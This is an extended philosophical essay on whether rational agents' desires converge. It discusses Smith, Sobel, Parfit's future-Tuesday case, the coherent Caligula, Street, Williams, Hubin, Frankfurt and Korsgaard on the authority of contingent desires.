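Smith builds on Bernard Williams's account of good deliberation. Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Williams's deliberator has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and reasons correctly, which includes imagining the options properly and working out what would count as, say, an entertaining evening. Smith adds that the deliberator must not be depressed or apathetic, and must care about having a coherent and justified pattern of desires. Nothing on this list specifies what the deliberator must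 want. That makes the claim that everyone would agree interesting, because a philosopher could easily guarantee agreement by counting anyone who disagreed as irrational.

In *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Hills (2008) denies that rational deliberation has to make our desires systematically justifiable. This seems partly right. Ana loves the violin and her parents, and although no principle of hers covers both, it is hard to see what mistake she is making. The demand for unity is more persuasive when she treats similar cases differently, as with the two pupils, but even there she can achieve unity in more than one way. Her concern for her father, the first pupil and the colleague would fit a general desire that everyone should do well. It would also fit a desire that people who have been kind to her should do well, since the second pupil may not have been kind to her.

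### Why Smith wanted convergence

Smith saw that people could have general, unified desires and still want very different things. This worried him because his book, as Hubin (1999) describes it in *Converging on values*, aims to reconcile the objectivity of moral claims with their power to motivate, on the assumption that motivation depends on desire. If what is desirable depends on each person's own desires, however well organized, then what is right for Ana might not be right for Bea.

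Smith therefore added that a final desire escapes rational criticism only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond such criticism would share it. Desires that met this condition would be objective in the sense that all rational agents would share them. They would also give people reasons that didn't depend on what they already happened to want, although those reasons would still consist in facts about desire.

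The agreement also can't be accidental. Smith imagines that everyone in the actual world wants only that there be as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but in another possible world everyone might want only something else, and the moral facts there would be different. So the requirement covers every possible agent. Sobel observes that if it covered only actual agents, we could make ourselves right by killing the people who disagree.

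In 1994 Smith hoped that moral argument would produce this agreement. Coherence requires people to desire what they believe is desirable. As their arguments improved, their beliefs about what is desirable would become more alike, and so would their desires. He found some evidence for this in the history of ethics, where argument has helped to end disputes that once seemed hopeless. He also expected progress to speed up as religious thinking declined and people became better at critical thinking.

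### Sobel's doubts

Smith can answer one obvious objection, that people's tastes differ, as when Ana likes music and Bea doesn't. Sobel explains that Smith treats tastes as part of a person's circumstances. Smith prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, the wine bar down the road would be a good place to go. Ana and Bea can agree that a person has a reason to join an orchestra if she loves playing but not if she hates it, so they agree about what to want in each other's position. Sobel thinks Smith handles tastes as well as his opponents do.

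Ideals are more difficult. Sobel borrows a distinction from Allan Gibbard, who opposes cruelty unconditionally and wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Ana might regard music the same way. If she pictures herself at fifty, bored by the violin and happy to sell it, she may hope she would keep playing anyway. Bea might think this absurd, because to her, liking music is like liking beer. To agree fully, they would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then on the ideals themselves. Agreement about morality would not be enough, because Ana need not think Bea is immoral or irrational for living without music.

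Whether rational agents would want the same things also depends on how precisely we describe their desires. Perhaps all rational agents want to live well and avoid mistakes, but discovering this would end few moral or personal disputes. Sobel points out that if the required level of detail is left open, a defender of convergence can answer any disagreement by describing the desires more vaguely.

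Sobel also questions why reasons should depend on convergence. Smith had argued that without it, two people discussing what there is reason to do would be talking about different things, because each would mean reasons relative to their own desires. But Ana and Bea can both discuss what *Ana* has reason to do, and one of them can be wrong. Smith also argued that a desire Ana could rationally have lacked is arbitrary and so cannot support a reason, but followers of Hume deny exactly this. Smith's position also implies, implausibly, that if rational agents turned out to disagree, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain, or to choose a flavour of ice cream they liked over one that disgusted them.

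Smith's historical evidence is weak too. Sobel notes that many moral arguments succeeded despite poor facts or logic, because the audience could not easily object or already shared the speaker's upbringing and moral vocabulary. Much past agreement also rested on religious authority, which Smith did not expect rational people to rely on. To support a claim about all possible agents, Smith would need cases where good reasoning led people with radically different desires to agree.

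A single determined dissenter would defeat the claim that coherent agents would come to want the same things. *The Moral Problem* discusses Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to give up crime. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's reply to Harman is inadequate, and that Smith's requirement makes moral facts depend on unanimous agreement. Smith suggests that people who reason from bad premises are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. But a criminal could listen carefully to everyone else, admit that he might be wrong, and still not care about his victims.

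Smith now accepts that his argument for convergence failed. He explains why with two invented philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent reasoners, and each has considered the other's premises and found satisfying grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that morality rests on principles people could agree to. To say which of them is an ideal reasoner, we need to know whose premises deserve belief. We can't judge that by whether the premises lead to the truth about what is desirable, because we were supposed to find that truth by seeing what ideal reasoners agree on. Smith also concedes that he never managed to define intellectual arrogance without assuming which conclusions are correct.

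### The man who ignores Tuesdays

This argument fails, but we might still be able to use unity to show that some final desires are irrational. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is a good test. He satisfies the thin requirement. Suppose he scores a mild pain on Wednesday at −1, agony on Wednesday at −10 and agony next Tuesday at 0. He will choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, and he can do so without violating any of the four axioms.

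The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays seems to do badly on Smith's stronger requirement. A general desire to avoid future pain would explain why he fears it on the other six days, but Tuesday would be an unexplained exception. A scientist would want evidence before accepting a law of gravity that stopped working once a week, and perhaps desires should meet a similar standard. This would give us Parfit's verdict without assuming that pain is bad regardless of what anyone wants.

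However, the man could also make his desires simpler by no longer caring about future pain. He would then treat every day alike, but most of us would think he had become more irrational. We prefer the other correction because we already think pain matters. And if making exceptions is a fault, most people have it. Ana cares more about her own father than about equally sick fathers elsewhere, and few people would call this irrational. A defender of unity can reply that being someone's child is a relevant difference and being a Tuesday is not. That seems right, but it is a judgment about what matters, and unity was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

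Some of our reaction to the man may come from his conflict with his later self rather than from his indifference. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) responds to the philosopher Sharon Street, who points out that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier selves are effectively at war with his later ones and plot to leave the pain to the self who wakes up on Tuesday.

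We can change the example to remove the conflict. Suppose that the pain on Tuesday is as bad as ever, but he never wishes, then or afterwards, that he had chosen Wednesday. Parfit would still call him irrational. Someone who thinks that all reasons come from desires will have to say that he is very odd, but that his choice makes sense given what he cares about.

### The coherent Caligula

In a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, Gibbard raised the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. Unlike the man who ignores Tuesdays, who harms only himself, this Caligula wants other people to suffer. He knows what suffering is like, makes no mistakes about how to cause it, and has no other desire that conflicts with this one.

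Smith's notion of unity gives us little reason to call Caligula irrational. His general desire that others should suffer explains each of his particular projects, and he makes no exceptions for his friends. Ana, by comparison, has no single principle for balancing her music, her parents and her health. If unity were all that mattered, Caligula might be more rational than Ana.

The example of Caligula is especially awkward for constructivists, who hold that facts about what people have reason to do depend on what follows from their own practical point of view. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes how this works in Street's theory. If someone judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, and she can only do so by flying, she has a reason to fly even if she hasn't realized it. If she thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili, but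 it contains nuts, which she is allergic to, her judgment that she should live a long and healthy life takes priority because it has more support from her other judgments. So the theory allows people to be wrong about their reasons. But we can't correct Caligula in this way, because he has no deeper commitment that counts against torture.

Followers of Kant reply that no such person is possible, since anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to respecting others. Realists accept that he is possible but say he is wrong to torture people, whatever follows from his point of view. Street accepts that he is possible and that he would have reason to torture people. This is less alarming than it sounds, because his victims still have every reason to stop him, and so does anyone who cares about them. But Street can't agree with most people that the suffering he causes also counts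 against what he is doing, and that he is missing this when he ignores it.

Tying reasons this closely to coherence also has a strange result for incoherent people. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* imagines a confused customer who judges both that he ought to have the soup instead of the salad and that he ought to have the salad instead of the soup. According to Street, someone who fully recognizes such a contradiction has not really made either judgment. If the customer's reasons depend on his judgments, he then seems to have no reason to eat either dish, although both are cheap, tasty and filling. It seems more natural to say that he has some reason to choose each dish and is mistaken about how strong these reasons are. Few people are this confused, but the example suggests that people's reasons to eat don't come from the coherence of their judgments.

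### What an ideal agent must want

Smith's later argument offers a better reply to Caligula than unity does. Smith starts with what it is to be an agent, rather than with moral beliefs that he then tries to make agree. He takes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that we can judge some kinds of thing by a standard that follows from what they are. A parasite feeds on a host at the host's expense, so one parasite is better *as a parasite* than another if it does this more successfully. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, so we can rank agents by how well they do this without first deciding what is morally good.

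An ideal agent is at the top of this ranking. They do what they have most reason to do, and do so robustly, meaning that they would still do it if circumstances were somewhat different. Smith thinks that if two theories of what people have reason to do are otherwise equally good and make equally modest assumptions about what exists, we should prefer the one whose ideal agents act on their reasons more robustly.

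Smith applies this test to the view he associates with Hume, on which an ideal agent has unified final desires and knows how to satisfy them. He adds self-control, which could be as simple as a habit of pinching oneself when about to do what one believes one has less reason to do. Such an agent will usually succeed, but their success is fragile. What they want now may lead them to frustrate what they will want later. Other people may also get in their way, unless those people happen to have compatible desires, are too weak to interfere or live too far away.

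Smith's solution is to make two final desires part of being an ideal agent. One is a desire to help, which is a desire that everyone have the ability to realize their desires and to learn how to do so. The other is a desire not to interfere with anyone's use of these abilities, unless they are using them to interfere with others. Both desires cover the agent's own future as well as other people. An agent who lacks either one is open to rational criticism, however coherent they are. If the desire not to interfere fails on occasion, the agent can still exercise self-control, because they recognize a reason to hold back. Smith also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so each can rely on the others to do the same.

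All ideal agents therefore share these two desires. Everyone else then has a reason to help and not to interfere, whether or not they care about doing so. *The Moral Problem* tried to establish this kind of reason, but it no longer depends on Shinger and Shcanlon coming to agree.

### Smith's reply to the hard cases

This argument gives Smith a direct answer to Caligula. Torture interferes with what the victims want, and it may destroy their ability to pursue anything else. Caligula lacks the desire not to interfere, which any ideal agent would have, so we can criticize him even if his desires form a perfect system. That desire doesn't extend to projects that consist in interfering with others, so his victims don't have to respect his wish to torture them.

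The argument also applies to the man who ignores Tuesdays. On Monday he makes sure that he can't avoid pain on Tuesday, when he will want very much to avoid it. Smith can criticize him for interfering with his own later desires, without appealing to the oddness of singling out a weekday or assuming that pain is bad. Smith need not criticize Ana for giving her cigarettes to a friend, although she will want them back tonight. If smoking would damage her ability to pursue what she wants later, the principle doesn't protect tonight's craving as it protects the man's desire to avoid pain.

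But Smith can't criticize every version of the man. If he really wouldn't mind the operation on Tuesday, and it did him no lasting damage, his earlier choice would not frustrate anything he wanted later. Perhaps that is the right result, since it is hard to say what would be wrong with the choice.

It is less clear that the argument should convince Caligula. He may accept that people are more secure if everyone helps and nobody interferes, but want only other people to live that way, because their restraint protects him and his own doesn't. Smith can answer that the standard for being a good agent is the same for all agents, so Caligula can't apply it to others and exempt himself. This seems fair if the standard includes these desires. But the argument for including them was that agents would then act on their reasons more robustly, and Caligula is more secure when other people have the desires,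 whether or not he has them himself.

The test of robustness is also open to question. Suppose that, according to some theory, people have reason to do only what nobody could ever prevent, such as thinking a certain thought. Its ideal agents would be extremely robust, but that would not show that the theory was true. Smith would reply that it leaves out too many of our reasons, and he requires theories to be comparable in what they explain. But followers of Hume will say that Smith's own theory is robust partly because it changes what people have reason to do. Smith says only that his conception of an ideal agent is better than the Humean one, and leaves the argument that it is the best for another occasion.

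Caligula may also ask why he should care about being a good example of an agent. Rawls noted that calling a man a good spy doesn't commit us to approving of spying, and a parasite isn't making a mistake when it lets its host recover. Smith thinks agency is different because we can't reason about what to do without being agents. Korsgaard makes a similar claim about the unity of an agent. Both have to explain why something we can't avoid being should set the standard we ought to meet.

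Even if Smith is right, he has argued for only limited agreement. He admits that the reasons to help and not to interfere are vague, and that his argument doesn't fix how much weight each should have against the other or against the agent's own projects. He suggests that people could make these reasons more definite by agreeing on social rules, or by using reflective equilibrium again with the reasons as the starting point. Such limited agreement is far from the full convergence that Sobel doubted, but it is enough to condemn torture, so it is more than an empty agreement that everyone should live well.

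On Smith's view, Ana and Bea each have reason to support the other's ability to pursue the life she wants, and neither may interfere with the other's pursuit of it. Neither has to change her mind about music. Smith now thinks he was wrong to expect that no final desires would be arbitrary. Beyond what they owe to each other and to their future selves, ideal agents may want quite different things, and he thinks this is what leaves people free to decide how to live. Ana could have been as indifferent to music as Bea and been no less ideal an agent.

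## Does it matter that our desires could have been different?

Critics of plan-based theories think it matters a great deal that Ana could have been indifferent to music. Their argument has four steps:

1. A rational plan takes its content from a person's final desires.
2. The person could have had different final desires without making any mistake of fact or reasoning.
3. If something could have been different without any mistake, it cannot bind a person unconditionally.
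4. So a rational plan cannot bind a person unconditionally.

Most advocates of plans accept that a plan's content comes from the agent's desires. Smith partly disputes that those desires could have been different, since he thinks every ideal agent wants to help others and not to interfere with them, but even he accepts that caring about music is contingent. So the argument depends mainly on whether something contingent can bind unconditionally.

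In some cases, it seems that a choice we could have made differently can still bind us. Suppose Ana promises to play at a friend's wedding. She could have declined without making a mistake, but now she has to turn up even if she no longer feels like it. A critic can reply that the promise binds her only because people ought to keep their promises, and that this principle doesn't depend on what she wants. A plan would need similar support, perhaps from a principle that people ought to pursue their final ends. That principle could not come from Ana's desires, because it is supposed to explain why those desires matter.

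Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that any authority the plan has over Ana depends on what she wants. She loves music, and the plan might have authority over her for as long as she does. To rule this out, critics must also claim that authority which depends on a desire is not real authority.

### Kant on happiness

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes happiness as an idea that unites all of a person's inclinations in a sum. This sounds like a rational plan, but Kant doubts that anyone could draw one up. Riches may bring envy and worry, knowledge may only reveal unnoticed evils, and a long life may be a long misery. He thinks only someone who knew everything could say what would make them happy. Railton's fully informed adviser is meant to overcome this difficulty, but Kant also has an objection that more knowledge would not resolve. He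 holds that the things people are inclined to want would be worth nothing if people did not have those inclinations and the needs behind them.

Kant calls an imperative hypothetical if it prescribes a means to an end that people have. A doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing him may be equally good as instructions. The imperative no longer applies to anyone who gives up the end. Ana ought to practise the audition pieces if she is trying for the orchestra, but she loses that reason once she withdraws. Happiness is a special case because Kant thinks all human beings necessarily want it. Ana can't escape the advice to seek happiness, but what she should do to follow it still depends on her inclinations.

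A categorical imperative, by contrast, applies whatever a person wants. Kant thinks moral requirements are categorical, including a duty to develop one's talents, which Ana could fulfil by playing chess instead of the violin. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he adds that even if all rational beings took pleasure in the same things, their agreement would be accidental and could not produce a law, so his objection doesn't depend on people having different desires.

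In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay examines when such imperatives lapse. If on Monday Ana wants something she can get only by acting on Thursday, but by Thursday she no longer wants it, it would be unreasonable to insist that she go ahead. Even while someone still has an end, it may be reasonable for them to drop it. Finlay imagines wanting to give his wife a sapphire ring and finding that he could get one only by stealing. Wanting to give her the ring does not by itself rationally require him to steal, since he could give up the idea instead.

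Followers of Kant have used hypothetical imperatives to argue that not every requirement comes from desire. The rule that people ought to take the means to their ends seems to hold whatever their ends are, so anyone who accepts it can't object in principle to other requirements of the same kind. Finlay responds that there is no such rule. He argues that a command of reason must be one that people can break but can't intelligibly challenge, and that no version of the rule meets both conditions. For example, the rule can't require people to stop wanting whatever they can't acceptably achieve. It would be unreasonable to demand that someone stop valuing world peace because they believe that only slaughtering half the world's population would bring it about. Finlay's reply defends the view that all requirements come from desire, but it also means that Ana's plan has only the authority her desires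 can provide.

### Four worries about contingency

One worry about contingency is that people want different things. This need not be a problem for a theory of what is good for each person, because something can be good for Ana even if it isn't good for Bea, just as shoes can fit one person and not another.

Another worry is that desires change. Ana may be reluctant to commit to an orchestra if she expects to care only about money when she is fifty. This would be a problem even if everyone had the same desires at the same age.

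People may also doubt a desire because of what caused it. Perhaps Ana took up the violin only because a neighbour taught it cheaply, and would have become a chess player if the neighbour had taught chess. Finally, someone may worry that nothing justifies her love of music. Even if everyone shared it, kept it for life and acquired it in ideal circumstances, we could still ask what makes it worth having.

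### Desires that fit the cage

The worry about causes is most serious when people want little because they have had little. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this process, which the fox neither controls nor notices, from deliberately training oneself to want what is available. Sidgwick's sensible people do this deliberate training when they teach themselves not to long for fine weather. The economist Amartya Sen argues that people in lasting poverty often reduce their desires to what seems feasible, so measuring well-being by satisfied desires can make their lives look much better than they are.

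Suppose Mira grew up in a town where only boys learned instruments. She never wanted to play and is content with a life of housework. Her plan may satisfy all of Rawls's counting principles, and her indifference to playing might even survive Brandt's test.

It would be too hasty to reject her preference because of its history. Limited opportunities also helped to produce Ana's love of the violin, and someone who takes up swimming after an injury ends their running career may come to love swimming as much as anyone does. A suspicious history gives us a reason to check a desire, but doesn't show that the person should abandon it.

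The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar worry about beliefs. He had studied at Oxford, where most philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. He realised that if he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it, as most people who studied there did. This was disturbing because there is a truth about whether the distinction is sound, and his choice of university had no bearing on it. If Hume is right that desires don't represent anything, Ana's neighbour can't have caused her to miss the truth in this way.

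The same goes for Mira. Someone who thinks her good depends only on her informed desires can say that her town treated her unjustly by denying her a choice, and that she might have formed desires whose satisfaction would have made her happier. But they can't say she is mistaken to have her present desires if those desires survive every correction. Many people think she is still missing something worth having, and they need a different theory to explain why.

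### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams denies that reasons have to be independent of what a person happens to care about. Bagnoli (2025), in *The Predicament of Temporality*, describes Williams's settled view that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motivations. In one of Williams's examples, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, Williams thinks his family is wrong to say that he has a reason to.

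As Bagnoli explains, Williams thinks stepping back from one's present outlook works differently for beliefs and for decisions. Someone who reviews their beliefs is still trying to find the truth. But if Ana sets aside her love of music, her affection for her parents and her wish for security, she has nothing left to base a decision on. Williams says "there is no way to be a rational agent and no more", so he doesn't think Ana would become more rational by ignoring everything particular about herself.

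Williams also points out that a contingent desire can be unconditional in one respect. If Ana wants a comfortable room when she is eighty, she is assuming that she will still be alive. But her desire to finish a cycle of recordings might be what makes her want to go on living. Williams calls this a categorical desire. His example of someone without such desires is Elina Makropulos, a character who has used an elixir to live for more than three hundred years. Bored and indifferent to everything, she refuses to take any more. Bagnoli contrasts this with Kant's view that the way interests grow and fade threatens a person's unity, and that people have to counter the threat by reasoning. Williams thinks we can value our lives only because we are mortal and have desires that make us want to go on living.

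Williams's argument relies on the idea that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it. Brady (2011), in *New Waves in Metaethics*, reports that Julia Markovits finds many counterexamples to this. Some reasons would disappear if the person were fully rational. Ana may have a reason to take a course in clear thinking because she reasons badly. Other reasons cannot motivate even a fully rational person. If Ana's friends are waiting at her house with a surprise party that she would love, she has a reason to go home, but she can't act on it without spoiling the surprise. Markovits still thinks that reasons depend on motives, so she needs a different argument for that view.

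Another difficulty is what counts as sound deliberation. Bagnoli notes that requiring deliberation to be sound brings Williams closer to Kant. If deliberating soundly meant respecting other people, for example, everyone could reach moral reasons from whatever motivations they started with. Williams makes a good case that Ana's love of music gives her real reasons even though she might not have had it, but he doesn't show that all reasons must be contingent in the same way.

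### Hubin on reasons without a foundation

Reasons that depend on desires may still seem too accommodating. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares this complaint to the story of the king in *The Little Prince*, who says that even the stars obey him. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king checks an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight. He is never disobeyed, but only because he commands what would have happened anyway. Perhaps a plan for Ana to do what she wants has no more authority than the king's commands.

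Hubin replies that people often fail to do what their ends require. He imagines Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace because she thinks this will help, when only standing up to her mother would. Her own ends therefore give her a reason to act differently. If a healthy relationship is impossible but Amelia can't stop working for it while she values it, her other ends even give her a reason to try to stop valuing it.

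Hubin thinks the real worry is about where reasons begin. Ana's goal of joining the orchestra can give her a reason to practise, but critics say it does so only if she has a reason to join. If every end needs a reason, and there can be no reasons for final ends, then nobody has a reason to do anything.

To answer this, Hubin turns to the philosophy of law. A law is valid if it was made in accordance with a more basic law, but this chain must stop somewhere. Hans Kelsen thought that we have to presuppose the validity of the most basic law. H. L. A. Hart disagreed, arguing that the most basic rule is neither valid nor invalid because it determines what counts as valid within a legal system. He compared Kelsen's position to saying that we can only assume that the standard metre bar in Paris, the ultimate test of measurements in metres, is correct.

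According to Hubin, Ana's love of music is a brute fact about her, neither rational nor irrational in itself, and what it is rational for her to do depends on such facts. Her love of music can therefore give her reasons to act even if she has no further reason to love it.

Hubin admits that this makes such reasons less impressive. We can see that an action serves someone's ends without thinking that they should do it. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons those values give them. He says that followers of Hume should not regard practical rationality as "an objective matter", although there may be a fact about which actions a person's values support. So Hubin explains how Ana's plan can give her reasons, but he doesn't claim that they determine what she should do.

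### Frankfurt on what we cannot help caring about

Harry Frankfurt thinks that some desires have more authority than others because of their place in a person's will. In his early work, he distinguished wanting something from the higher-order desire to be moved by that want. Ana wants to smoke but wishes that desire didn't move her, whereas she is glad to be moved by her love of music. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* asks why the higher-order desire should have authority. If it needs approval from a still higher desire, the process never ends, and stopping at any level seems arbitrary. Frankfurt answers that stopping isn't arbitrary if the person has no conflict or doubt left, just as someone checking a sum can stop once they are confident of the answer.

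His later work adds that people can't help caring about some things. He describes a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes, she finds she cannot do it. The limit comes from her own will, not from a new argument or a loss of self-control, and she doesn't want to be free of it. Similarly, Ana might decide to take the office job and find she can't bring herself to sign the contract.

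Ana could have grown up without loving music, but that doesn't mean she can stop loving it now, or that she has to treat that love as optional. The alternative life is possible only for someone whose character developed differently. Frankfurt explains well why a person who knows her values could have been different can remain fully committed to them.

But being unable to stop caring about something doesn't make it worth caring about. Frankfurt can distinguish Ana's love of music from an unwelcome addiction because she endorses only one of them. He can't draw this distinction if a person wholeheartedly endorses something terrible, and he accepts that a wicked person can be wholehearted. Mira might also be unable to imagine giving up the role her town prepared her for. On Frankfurt's account, this inability gives the role authority for her, even if she never had a fair chance to want anything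 else.

### Street's Humean constructivism

According to Street, a person's reasons depend on which of their judgments about reasons withstand scrutiny in light of their other such judgments. Her theory implies that Caligula had reason to torture people. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, calls this view subjectivist because a person's reasons depend on what they in fact value. People can still be mistaken about their reasons on this view. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, discuss Street's example of a woman who wants to count blades of grass and fails to see that this gives her a reason to buy a calculator.

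In *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, Street (2012) defends this position against Korsgaard, who argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity. Street holds that there are facts about reasons only from the point of view of someone who already treats some things as reasons. If she is right, Ana can use some of her values to question others, but once she has set them all aside, the question of whether any of them matter has no answer. It would be like asking whether a building is taller without saying what it is taller than. Nothing could then satisfy the critic's demand for a plan with authority from outside every point of view.

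Street accepts that this applies to morality too. In a passage that Bagnoli quotes in an earlier paper, Street says that if her theory is correct, we must think of our relationship with morality as "more contingent" than it would be if morality followed from pure practical reason. Bagnoli objects that Street can't make sense of ethical judgments that carry a claim to authority over everyone. Other followers of Hume try to do better by starting from human social life. Julia Driver, for instance, argues that the practical point of view of social beings includes some reasons that apply to all of them. Bagnoli replies that these philosophers recognise the claim to universal authority but don't fully justify it.

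Her objection is much stronger for torture than for music. When people say that torture is wrong, they usually mean that it is wrong even for torturers who have no objection to it, such as the coherent Caligula. Ana can love music without thinking that Bea should, and if so, she loses nothing by admitting that Bea has no reason to love it. She may lose more if she sees music as an ideal and hopes that she would keep playing even if she stopped caring about it, because on Street's view she would then have no reason to continue unless her other values supported it.

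### Where justification stops

Hubin and Street can both argue that contingent desires are no worse off than anything else we try to justify. If we keep asking Ana why she practises, she will eventually say that she loves music, and she may have nothing further to add. But every justification stops somewhere. Someone who believes there is a violin on the table will say they can see it, and if we ask why they trust their eyes, they will soon run out of answers too. A philosopher who thinks music has value in itself must also stop at that claim. So we can't object to Ana's love of music on the grounds that nothing more basic supports it.

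A critic can agree that every justification stops somewhere but deny that all stopping places are equally good. People have to rely on their senses to get through a day, and they do so for much the same purposes. But Bea doesn't need music, and Ana's love of it gives Bea no reason to take it up.

The critic can also ask whether justification should stop at a desire. Hubin discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man in a peculiar state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear anything. Quinn couldn't see how this state gave the man even a weak reason to turn on a radio. Hubin replies that a disposition isn't enough, since people disposed to fall asleep in meetings don't thereby value doing so. That seems right, but it means that a plan has to start from what Ana values, and can't get its authority from her desires if they are only dispositions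 to bring things about.

Hubin suspects that Quinn would not have been satisfied with this either. We could add that the man enjoys turning on radios and regrets missing an opportunity, and still wonder whether he has a reason to do it. Enjoyment does seem to help, since few people would criticise a harmless hobby. But Ana would probably explain her practising by talking about the music and what is beautiful in it, rather than by describing her attitudes. Her critic will say that her justification stops at the beauty of the music, much as Parfit thinks a reason to avoid agony stops at what agony is like. Hubin can answer that this beauty gives her a reason only because she cares about it. The fact that justifications stop somewhere doesn't decide between these answers, but it does show that a final desire isn't defective merely because nothing further supports it.

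### What contingency leaves standing

The four worries threaten different kinds of objectivity. The table shows how each affects the value that Ana's plan gives to music.

| | Open to error | Shared by all rational agents | Binding whatever one wants | Independent of attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People want different things | Unaffected | Defeated if the differences survive full information and good reasoning | Unaffected | Unaffected |
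| Desires change | Unaffected | Unaffected | Defeated if the reason lapses with the desire | Unaffected |
| Upbringing or scarcity shaped the desire | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Not defeated, but the desire is weaker evidence of such a value |
| Nothing justifies the desire except that the person has it | Defeated for final desires only | Possible only by coincidence | Defeated | Defeated |

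Differences between people matter less than critics often assume. People disagree about what is healthy, but this doesn't show that health depends on their opinions. A change of mind doesn't always cancel a reason either. Ana promised to play at the wedding, so she still has a reason to play even if she no longer wants to. The causes of a desire matter most to someone who treats desires as evidence of what is valuable, because upbringing could have produced the same desire whether or not its object had any value.

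The lack of any further justification is the most serious problem for the claim that a rational plan makes values objective. If Ana has reason to play only because she loves music, then she wouldn't be bound to play if her desires were different, and the value of playing depends on her attitudes. She can still be wrong about what fits her plan. She could even have reason to give up her love of music if it kept her from everything else she cared about, as Amelia might with her hopes for her mother. But neither Ana's love of music nor Bea's indifference to it could be a mistake in itself.

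## Can the unity of the agent supply what desires lack?

If neither loving music nor being indifferent to it is a mistake, nothing in Ana's desires themselves seems to give them authority over her. Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (lectures 1992, expanded book 1996) that authority comes from the person who has the desires, and from what it takes for that person to act at all. *Self-Constitution* (2009) develops the idea that people make themselves into unified agents by acting.

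### Stepping back from a desire

Korsgaard starts from a difference between people and other animals. An animal is conscious of the world, but it doesn't pay attention to its own desires, so it simply acts on them. Ana can notice that she wants a cigarette, step back from the craving and ask whether it is a reason to smoke. According to Korsgaard, a desire gives her a reason if she can still endorse acting on it after this scrutiny.

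Ana needs something to test the craving against. She could say that smoking is simply worth doing, but Korsgaard doubts that we can look at a desire or its object and see that it has authority. Korsgaard thinks people believe in such facts only because they are already confident about what they ought to do. Ana could instead appeal to another desire, such as her wish to relax, but she can question that desire too.

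Korsgaard responds by asking what Ana is doing when she decides. It seems to Ana that she is something over and above her desires and chooses among them, though to an observer it may look as if her strongest desire wins. To act is to make herself, rather than a force within her, the cause of an end. *Self-Constitution* compares this to a state in which desire makes proposals and reason decides whether to adopt them. We can then attribute the result to the whole person, as we attribute a law to a country rather than to whoever proposed it.

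Ana needs a principle for this. If she endorsed whatever she felt like doing at each moment, we couldn't distinguish her choices from one desire after another moving her to act. Korsgaard compares this to promising to be faithful to your lover until you are attracted to someone else. When Ana decides to practise every morning, her decision has to cover the mornings when she would rather stay in bed. Following Kant, Korsgaard adds that nothing outside Ana's will can impose this principle, and her desires count as outside it. The only requirement left is that the principle be one she could will as a law, which is how Korsgaard understands Kant's categorical imperative.

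Korsgaard illustrates the requirement with an example from Plato. It is fine to keep my own weapon because I want it, and to refuse to return yours because you have gone mad and may hurt someone, but it is wrong to refuse to return yours because I want it. The third case has the same purpose as the first and the same action as the second, so she concludes that whether a principle can be a law depends on how the action and the purpose fit together.

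Kant's moral law further requires us to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. Korsgaard admits she hasn't yet shown that anyone must accept this law, because a law for Ana's will might cover only the interests of her own life. A rational plan would be a law of this kind, and Ana would then be what Korsgaard calls an egoist.

Korsgaard thinks the argument explains why Ana's decisions have authority over her. A philosophy department can require its own students to take logic, but it can only advise everyone else to. Likewise, the fact that it would be a good idea to stop smoking doesn't oblige Ana to stop until she makes it a law for herself. She may still give in to her craving. But she can't deliberate without thinking she ought to do what she concludes she has reason to do, and if she smokes anyway, she will reproach herself. The argument doesn't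 yet establish which conclusions she should reach.

### Violinist and daughter

Korsgaard thinks people reach such conclusions in light of their practical identities. A practical identity is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. Ana thinks of herself as a violinist, which gives her a reason to practise even on a day when she doesn't feel like it. She also thinks of herself as a daughter, so she has a reason to visit her father when he is ill. She may even have an obligation to visit him, since leaving him alone would be incompatible with the kind of daughter she takes herself to be.

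Korsgaard finds evidence for this in ordinary speech, as when someone says "I couldn't live with myself if I did that." She also points out that "integrity" originally meant oneness, and that we use the word for people who live up to their own standards. She thinks we do this because living up to them is what makes someone one person. If Ana betrayed an identity that mattered enough to her, she could no longer think of herself in the way that makes her life worth living. Korsgaard describes this as being "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead", and says this is why some obligations are unconditional.

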